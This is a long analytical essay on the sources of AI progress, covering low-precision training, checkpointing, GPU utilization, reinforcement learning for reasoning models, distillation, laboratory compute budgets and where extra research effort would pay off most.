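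DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. These take half as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and chips can in principle multiply them twice as fast, but they cover a much smaller range. Developers multiply each group of numbers by a common factor to fit them into that range. If one number in the group is extremely large, the factor needed to fit it shrinks the small ones so much that they round to zero or close to it. DeepSeek used small groups, with a separate factor for every 128 intermediate results and every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an extreme value could reduce precision only within its own group.

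The chips were also imprecise when adding up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, errors reached nearly 2%, so DeepSeek's program moved the partial sums to 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats the need for this custom code as evidence that earlier 8-bit methods had not been stable enough to save money.

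DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes earlier research and experiments. It may also exclude time lost to failures, because DeepSeek seems to have calculated the pretraining total from its training speed. Its reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, multiplied by 14.8 trillion tokens, gives exactly the 2.664 million hours it reports for pretraining.

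DeepSeek's methods don't work equally well everywhere. Tao and colleagues found that overlapping communication with computation could slow both enough to outweigh the time saved. Recalculating intermediate results let them fit larger models into memory, but recalculating them for every block reduced training speed by about a fifth.

### Failures and recovery

All the chips in a training run depend on one another, so one failure can stop the whole run. Engineers reduce the work lost by saving checkpoints, or copies of the model and the optimizer from which training can resume. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The individual chips were fairly reliable. If all 16,384 were running, this rate equals one unexpected stop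 per chip about every six years.

Despite the interruptions, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant intervention by staff.

A simple calculation shows why fast checkpoints matter. Suppose that saving takes c minutes, the program saves every t minutes, and failures come M minutes apart on average. Saving takes up a share c/t of the time, and each failure destroys about t/2 minutes of work, so the total share lost is

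c/t + t/(2M)

If each save pauses training for c minutes and failures come M minutes apart on average, a run loses the least time by saving every √(2cM) minutes, and the fraction lost is then √(2c/M). Meta's unexpected interruptions came about 186 minutes apart. With a one-minute pause, saving every 19 minutes would be best, and the run would lose 10% of its time even before counting restarts. With a five-second pause, it would lose 3%. With eight times as many equally reliable chips, failures would come every 23 minutes, and the loss with a one-minute pause would be 29%. Checkpoint code that is fast enough for one cluster can therefore be far too slow for a larger one.

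The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes this work in unusual detail. Reflection pretrained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips for 21.9 days. The run had to recover 103 times. Training typically resumed after about ten minutes and took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of full speed. In 19 cases, it crashed again before fully recovering.

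Reflection relaunched the run for the last fifth of the training steps with better hardware checks, different alert thresholds and a new checkpoint schedule. The share of time spent on progress that wasn't later lost rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a 1.26-fold gain, the same as Muon's in the speedrun. The 92.3% figure covers only 3.4 days, so luck may have contributed. Replacing a single normalization kernel also cut the time per step by 10%, because the old one occupied processors that the communication code needed.

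OpenAI staff described similar difficulties in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025. The model needed more computing power than one cluster could supply, so they had to make training work across several. Many crashes that seemed to have different causes came from one rarely triggered bug in PyTorch's summation function. The staff estimated that five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, which suggests that much of the work on a large run only has to be done once.

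### Utilization in reports from 2023 to 2026

Reported utilization has not risen despite this engineering. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates that Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA at 49.5% utilization. The table compares this with later runs, measuring utilization against each chip's 16-bit peak.

| Run | Chips | Utilization | Useful operations per chip per second |
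|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 49% | 154 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 41% | 400 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% | 385–432 trillion |
| Olmo-core test, 2026 | 512 B300 | 38% | 858 trillion |
| Beam, 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% | about 470 trillion |

Useful speed per chip has tripled or more, while utilization has stayed level or fallen. The newer chips are much faster, and memory and networks have to keep up with them. Most of the newer models are also mixtures of experts. Beam's utilization was 21% during undisturbed training and averaged 18% over all steps. The run made no lasting progress 23% of the time, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, so overall the chips delivered about 14% of their peak.

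These percentages are only roughly comparable. DeepSeek's two figures differ because the higher one counts the whole attention table and the lower one counts only the half that the model uses. The Olmo-core test used 8-bit arithmetic for much of its work, so its 38% would be about 19% if measured against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) also compares 4-bit training with the 16-bit peak. This is useful for comparing speeds but doesn't show how busy the 4-bit circuits are. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 6,144 GPUs in which the engineers switched to 16-bit arithmetic. The speed hardly changed, but reported utilization went up because it was measured against a lower peak.

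### The dispute over how to count systems work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find improvements that have the same effect as multiplying compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and occasionally by 10. He included better ways of running a model on the hardware, and guessed that together these improvements multiplied effective compute by about 4 each year. His team's 2020 estimate, which left out hardware efficiency, was a factor of 1.68 a year.

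Byrnes objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, far more than known improvements can explain. But Amodei gave 4x a year as the rate "today" and thought progress had sped up. If the rate was 1.68x a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4x by 2025, the gain over seven years would be about 330-fold. Byrnes considers this kind of reading too generous, although it fits Amodei's words better.

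Systems engineering can't keep producing large multipliers on fixed hardware. Raising utilization from 41% to 100% would be a 2.4-fold gain, equal to less than eight months of progress at fourfold a year. Going from 16-bit to 1-bit numbers might add another factor of 16 if speed rose in proportion, but the two gains together would equal less than three years of progress at that rate. However, each new generation of chips and each larger cluster creates new inefficiencies for engineers to remove.

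Byrnes's second objection is that engineering that only restores utilization is counted twice. Suppose the company in Byrnes's example doubled its chips from 10,000 to 20,000.

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the expansion | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineering work | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

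Useful compute only doubled, so crediting the chips with a factor of 2 and the engineers with 1.5 overstates the gain, since together they make a factor of 3. Byrnes would attribute the whole doubling to compute. An equally consistent split credits the chips with the 1.33-fold gain they would have brought on their own and the engineers with 1.5, which makes engineering's share 58% on a log scale. Byrnes's method suits forecasts based on chip purchases, as long as engineers keep utilization steady. The second split is better for judging what the engineers contributed.

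Number formats also make it hard to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones. Byrnes notes that if a new chip supports numbers with fewer bits and engineers make them work for training, outsiders will see a cheaper chip, while the company may report an algorithmic gain.

Some of the researchers who ran the data and retraining experiments argue that systems work matters chiefly because it makes larger runs possible, which a multiplier measured at a fixed scale can't capture. Llama 3 405B supports this argument, since Meta could not have trained it without dividing the model among chips, a step that a small model on one machine doesn't need. But larger runs also require money, electricity and chips, and by the same reasoning one could credit the entire gain to any of them. The argument shows that small-scale tests undervalue systems work, but not by how much.

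A fair accounting would count each factor once:

effective compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilization × share of time kept × compute multipliers

The multipliers would cover only savings in operations, and every run would use the same rules for utilization. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) applies part of this approach to training runs on 64 GPUs, dividing the operations in each run by its utilization. One model design initially looked better per operation than another, but the second got about 1.2 times as much computation from the same chips, which changed the comparison.

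Mixture-of-experts models can save much less GPU time than their operation counts suggest. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as comparable models with one, and average utilization fell from 35.7% to 22.0%. If the extra experts halved the operations needed to reach a given loss, they would cut GPU-hours by a factor of only about 1.2. The researchers hadn't tuned their code for speed, and better systems work could recover much of the difference, so part of the architecture's benefit depends on engineering.

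A company could measure its engineers' contribution directly by running last year's training software on this year's cluster. Differences in speed would show up within a few hundred steps, so the test would use far less compute than retraining an old model to compare its final loss. Differences in recovery from failures would take days or weeks to measure. If the old software couldn't run on the new cluster, the company could report the largest run it could support, which would be a more informative measure of its value than a speedup multiplier.

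## Gains made after pretraining

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns pretraining, but reasoning models, which first came out in 2024, owe much of their skill to a later stage of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that AI progress sped up that year. The speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, as one would expect from the training method.

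### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train it on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely, so nobody has to write out a correct solution.

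GRPO, the algorithm behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, scores each attempt as

(r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, none of them is better than average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%. The method therefore works only on a base model that can already solve some of the problems.

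Gains made after pretraining are hard to assign to a single source. The training method is an algorithmic idea, but collecting problems and writing the programs that check answers is data work. Generating millions of long answers quickly is systems work, and a capable base model requires scale and good pretraining data. The whole gain depends on each of these, so an ablation that removes any one of them could make it appear responsible for nearly all of the gain.

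### What went into DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, without first showing it any worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

The base model mattered a lot. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and never improved much on the AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But size doesn't explain everything, because the same method later brought a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. Pretraining data probably made the difference. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code,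 including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

GRPO itself seems to have contributed less. PPO, an older method, needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one setting was left at its usual value, but nearly as well once DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO mainly saved memory and tuning. The more important idea was to reward only correct answers and the required format, and let the model find its own way of reasoning. DeepSeek also tried more elaborate ideas, rewarding individual steps and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do, but gave up on both.

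DeepSeek's data included about 80,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. For more than 7,600 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated tests. It discarded tests that correct solutions failed, and selected ones that caught wrong solutions.

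R1-Zero's training used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours, just under 4% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's engineers sped up the generation of the longest answers, ran the slow checking programs while the chips did other work, and moved idle models out of the chips' memory. This systems work fell short on software-engineering tasks, which took so long to check that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. The model improved less on these tasks, and the final R1 scored only 49.2% on a benchmark of real programming problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

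R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built the final R1 in several stages.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Code editing (Aider) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 12.2 | 24.7 |
| Dev1: base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 6.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2: reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
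| Dev3: base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| R1: reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

Dev3 shows how an algorithmic gain can turn into data. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the original base model on examples, about 600,000 of which were correct solutions from the model that had just been through reinforcement learning. Dev3 did slightly better on the AIME than Dev2, although it was trained only to imitate examples. Those solutions wouldn't have existed without reinforcement learning, but someone who saw only the base model and Dev3 would credit the whole improvement to better data.

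### Reasoning in units of pretraining compute

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would match the gains from reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 performed like a GPT-4o with about 9 times the pretraining compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate is about 10 times, within a range of 1 to 100.

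The gain from reasoning is a one-time gain, and it varies with the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Ho and Berg suggest that the gain may exceed the transformer's, but that holds only if the transformer's multiplier is fixed at about 7. In retraining experiments by Gundlach's team, the transformer's multiplier was in the hundreds at 2023 levels of compute.

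The estimate also combines better training with longer answers. To separate them, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Training and longer answers contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a roughly 3.2-fold gain from training multiplied by a roughly 3.2-fold gain from longer answers. But even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the old one, so some of the gain attributed to training may also come from longer answers.

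Extended thinking multiplied the length of Claude's answers by a further 10 to 20, and users pay for the extra tokens in every answer. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* therefore treats reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make long answers useful. DeepSeek's results fit this view, but they also show that longer answers need the training to be useful. On a set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with about 700 tokens per answer, and R1 solved 61.8% with about 8,800. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did and barely improved GPT-4o's score. The two models differ in other ways, but sampling more answers clearly did not replace learning to check and correct a single answer.

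### The slope and ceiling of the training curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing which choices matter in this stage of training. They described each run with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R₀ its starting value and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B the steepness of the rise.

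Larger batches, longer answers and a different loss function raised the performance ceiling. Changes in how the algorithm averages the loss or rescales the rewards mostly affected how quickly a run approached it. A systems change that let some chips keep generating answers while others updated the model reduced idle time, so training reached about the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked better on a small compute budget had a lower ceiling and performed worse on a large one.

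One of the biggest gains came from doing the last layer's calculations in 32-bit arithmetic, which raised the ceiling on the success rate from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the algorithm depends on the ratio between them. Above a success rate of 0.52, the gain can't be expressed as a compute multiplier, because no amount of extra compute would get the model there without the change.

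How much credit that fix gets still depends on the order in which components are added. When Khatri and colleagues removed it from their finished recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, but a larger model did worse. In general, removing any single component hardly changed the performance ceiling and mainly made training less efficient. The recipe beat four established ones, and all its components came from earlier work. Scale also mattered, as a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the extra compute used to pretrain the larger model.

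The ceilings are less certain than the slopes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears so late in training that most budgets don't reach it. Before that point, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve with a plateau. In the paper's tests, both formulas reliably predicted results in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them. In the largest run by Khatri's team, the prediction also held when compute doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

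### Changing the tasks or the algorithm

Other researchers have kept the training method fixed and changed the tasks. They train models in environments, which are simulated settings such as a database, a website or a puzzle generator, each with a program that checks the result. A single environment can often generate unlimited problems, so *RLVE* (2025) could test the effect of variety separately from the effect of quantity. Models trained on 256 environments did better in unfamiliar environments than models trained on 16, 4 or 1.

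Several studies show the same pattern. *SCALER* (2026) kept the training budget fixed and found small but steady gains as the number of environments rose from 8 to 2,739. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no environments to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller returns after the first 500. This comparison measures the effect of data less cleanly, since the starting point presumably had no such training. *EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, though a smaller gain is unsurprising when the second step added only 10 environments and the first added 25. The difficulty of the environments matters too. In *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on records of agents working in harder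 environments raised the share of office tasks it completed from 4% to 11%.

Changing the algorithm while keeping the data fixed produced smaller differences. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. None was significantly better than the original, and one was clearly worse. Li estimates that model size changes scores on a test of school mathematics by about 50 percentage points, the general type of training by about 10, and the loss function by about 1.

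These figures partly reflect how much each factor varied. The largest model had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the 20 loss functions were variations on one method. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. Rankings from small models did not hold for larger ones. The version of DPO that did worst at 1.5 billion parameters came first at 7 billion. On harder mathematics problems, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

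*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied one factor at a time on a travel-planning test. Increasing model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the best success rate from 34.9% to 62.8%. At each model size, the best of four reward designs beat the worst by 3 to 6 points. About 1,000 training problems of mixed difficulty gave the best balance between performance on this test and on unrelated questions.

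No public study has yet divided post-training gains among scale, data, systems work and algorithmic ideas. The studies by Li and by Wu's team come closest, but they change one factor at a time, which doesn't show how the factors interact, and neither measures the contribution of systems work. The overall rate of progress is also unknown. Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure for post-training, an informal estimate of 3-fold a year that Anthropic published without an explanation.

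### Distillation and the cost of the teacher

Developers can pass on the gains from reinforcement learning by training other models on the answers of a model that has been through it. DeepSeek tested this on a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought the model to 47.0% on the AIME. Fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 examples from R1 instead brought it to 72.6%. The smaller model learned more from R1's examples than from its own attempts, but R1 has 671 billion parameters.

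Synthetic data of this kind can lack variety, because a model without source material tends to write the same few things. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* reports that when Claude was asked for stories about a historical event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Developers get more variety and fewer errors by giving the model a source, such as a Wikipedia article, and they can discard wrong answers when a program can check them. An environment can therefore also supply text for ordinary fine-tuning.

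The true saving depends on how many models share the teacher. DistilBERT, for example, used about 3% of the compute that had trained BERT. If n small models share one teacher, and each would otherwise have needed as much compute as BERT, the saving per model is

1 / (0.03 + 1/n)

| Small models sharing the teacher | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 25 |
| Teacher counted as free | 33 |

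The travel-planning models from Wu's team are a recent example of small models trained on a larger model's output. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved only 0.1% of the test problems, so reinforcement learning would have had few complete successes to learn from. The researchers had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, attempt 5,000 similar problems and kept 1,198 successful attempts, which averaged 10,300 tokens. Fine-tuning on these raised the small model's success rate to 19.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.8%. Kimi K2.5, which is far larger, solved fewer than 15% of the problems.

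| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model once on the 1,198 attempts | 5 × 10^17 |
| Generating all 5,000 attempts | 4 × 10^18 |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 |

A study that counts only the small model's training leaves out the two larger figures, so its regression counts the teacher's compute as software progress. Many models have teachers that such a study would miss. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed little compute for reinforcement learning, but had first learned from examples written by other reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from an early version of R1, so Ho and Berg decided that comparing it with the final R1 would not cleanly measure what reasoning training adds.

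Whether to count the cost of training the teacher model depends on who is using distillation. A company that wants to match an existing model can train on that model's answers without paying for the original training, so distillation saves it money. The developer with the best model has no better teacher to learn from. Epoch AI notes that distillation lowers the cost of existing capabilities but does not let the largest training run reach higher ones.

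## How laboratories divide their effort, and where more would pay

Final training runs account for only a small part of what AI laboratories spend on computing power for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing power in 2024, about a tenth of it on the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds broadly similar shares at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

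| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

The OpenAI figure comes from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. With one year, the share for final runs would be 12%, and with three years it would be 8%. The cost of the largest run, GPT-4.5, is much less certain. Epoch AI's low estimates for the number of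 chips, the length of the run and the hourly price give a cost of about $130 million, and its high estimates give about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the total. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and without them it would be about 12%.

These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs did, final runs would account for about 18% of all operations.

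The filings of 2026 involve far larger sums but don't separate spending on experiments from spending on final runs. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, came to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half of the year. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public next year, which may bring better figures.

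### Why budgets are weak evidence of what works

It is tempting to conclude that experiments must be very productive if OpenAI spends nine times as much on them as on final runs. A simple model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a laboratory spends T on its final run and R on research, and that the research makes training R^g times as efficient. Effective compute is then proportional to

T × R^g

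If training efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power g, the best ratio of research spending to training spending under a fixed total budget is g. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was about 9.4. If that was the best choice, g was also about 9.4, and doubling the research budget would have made training almost 700 times as efficient, which is not believable.

The model leaves out two reasons to spend money on research. A better method helps every later AI model, while a final training run produces only one. Companies also want AI models that are cheap to run, which limits the size of the final run however much money they have. Separately, these figures count generating synthetic data as research, though it is closer to training.

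Spending is also an unreliable measure of an input's value, because the most valuable inputs can be cheap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilization could do that in 28 hours, which would cost less than $60 at $2 an hour.

Budgets also reflect how predictable an investment is. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. Nobody can promise, he said, that a group of researchers will come up with something.

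### Who does the data work

Laboratories publish even less about how they divide their staff. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams that do nothing but produce new reinforcement learning environments. This is hearsay, but it suggests the leading companies take at least this kind of data work seriously.

Elsewhere, data work has had low status. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for uses such as health care, farming and wildlife conservation. Interviewees said that model work brought prestige, publications and citations, which helped people get jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track, so employers rarely rewarded them. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling. Universities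 taught with small, clean datasets, so graduates had little practice with the messy data they met at work.

Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", the researchers' term for a data problem that causes damage later. One team in India trained a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers rejected the predictions, and the team discovered that most past attacks were missing from its data. Some teams responded to weak results by adjusting hyperparameters when the problem was in the data.

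The researchers conducted these interviews in 2020 and found their subjects through professional networks and developer communities. The interviewees worked on applied projects, where teams often have to collect their data from scratch, so their experience may not carry over to companies that train large language models. Those companies also earn money from models that work, regardless of who gets the citations. But where low status does keep people away from data work, too few people do it, and an extra hour spent on it should improve results unusually much.

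### The return on the next hour

A laboratory deciding whom to hire needs to know how much a little more effort on each source of progress would add. Shares of past progress measure the total gain from all the effort so far, so even perfect knowledge of them would not show where the next hour of work should go. For example, suppose that n person-years of work on a source give a compute multiplier of n^g, where g is 0.5 for data work, 0.3 for systems work and 0.15 for algorithmic ideas.

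| Source | Person-years so far | Compute multiplier so far | Past log share | Gain from one more person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data work | 100 | 10 | 63% | 0.5% |
| Systems work | 30 | 2.8 | 28% | 1.0% |
| Algorithmic ideas | 10 | 1.4 | 9% | 1.4% |

Data work has contributed the most to progress so far, but adding another person to it would now help the least because the laboratory already has so many people working on it. The next person should work on algorithmic ideas, even though these have contributed the least so far.

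Data work should still get more than half of the effort. The best division of the same 140 person-years would be about 74 for data, 44 for systems and 22 for ideas, which would raise the total multiplier from 39 to only about 43. When returns diminish smoothly, a laboratory loses little by getting the split somewhat wrong.

Real returns are less smooth, because one input can be nearly useless without another. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did little for its smallest base models, so a better base model would have helped more than another month of work on the training algorithm. Inputs can also partly replace one another. In Patel and Han's experiment, the newer recipe saved much less compute once the data had improved. In either case, the best use of the next hour of work changes whenever the laboratory improves something else.

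New ideas are even harder to value because their returns are so uneven. Suppose a team can spend a year on a refinement certain to give a multiplier of 1.1, or on a search with a 2% chance of finding a multiplier of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the expected gains are almost the same (0.095 and 0.092). If fifty teams all choose refinements and the gains multiply in full, the combined multiplier is 117. But gains from refinements often don't multiply in full. The refinements that Gundlach's team combined in one transformer gave only about 23% of the predicted gain on a log scale. At that rate, the fifty refinements would give a multiplier of about 3. If all fifty teams search instead, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one hundredfold improvement, and otherwise they find nothing.

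The odds in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A company with a single team and a launch date might sensibly choose the refinement anyway. Someone who can pay for fifty teams and wait for results has much more reason to search.

### More data and engineering work

The best argument for more data and engineering work is that it reliably improves models without anyone needing a brilliant idea. Better public datasets, a retuned learning rate for AdamW and Reflection's changes to its hardware checks and checkpoints all brought sizeable gains without a new architecture or optimizer. A manager who assigns ten people to such problems can expect most of them to produce something useful.

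Each of these gains also becomes more valuable as budgets grow. Saving 1% of the compute is worth $1 million on a $100 million run and $10 million on a $1 billion run.

Sutskever's main doubt is about what models learn from the extra data. He suspects that when developers choose environments for reinforcement learning, they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want a new model to do well on. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Training like the first student's could explain why models do so well on tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use.

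The Apple experiments support part of this objection, since data filtered to suit some benchmarks lowered the average score on others. But a narrow gain can still be worth paying for if customers need that skill, and a company can buy environments for one field after another. The objection is strongest against the expectation that each new environment will make the model better at everything.

### More search for new ideas

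Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research has become the bottleneck again. He argues that the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He says another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. In his view, the most basic problem is that models generalize much worse than people, who learn from far less data. People learn well even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them, and he takes this as evidence that a better learning method exists.

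Sara Hooker, formerly vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, reaches a similar conclusion from the record of published models. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become very uncertain. Many recent gains came from methods that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning, distillation and step-by-step reasoning. Scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss, but not how well a model will do particular tasks.

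Her most striking evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about the essay, gives two of the examples. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of the parameters. But these comparisons are of size, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. By the 6ND rule, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B, which trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, used about 4 × 10^24. Falcon was therefore 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. That is still a substantial difference, but better data could explain it as easily as new ideas could.

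Hooker's older argument about hardware is harder to answer. She argued in 2020 that ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips, not because they are better, as recounted in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (Kahn, 2026). The transformer suits GPUs extremely well. A good idea that runs slowly on GPUs may therefore get too little attention, although a laboratory with a hundred thousand GPUs has good reason to prefer ideas that run fast on them.

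Sutskever and Hooker both have a financial interest in being right. Sutskever's company, SSI, has raised $3 billion to do research, and Hooker's start-up, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build models that adapt to a task without expensive retraining. Companies that have committed to buying chips have a far larger financial interest in the opposite view. *Is AI progress slowing down?* advises against trusting industry leaders' forecasts because they have changed their minds about scaling so often, and it calls it premature to declare scaling dead.

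### More compute

Compute has the best record of any input. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that investment in compute has reliably improved models, and that extra compute also allows more experiments on new ideas. It can therefore help even if ideas are the bottleneck. The value of some ideas is only visible at large scale, so a laboratory with little compute may never find out that it has a good one.

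Returns to compute diminish, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out. If the reducible part of the loss falls as C^(−0.1), every doubling of compute cuts it by about 7%. Doubling a $50 million run costs an extra $50 million, and the same percentage cut costs ten times as much when starting from a $500 million run.

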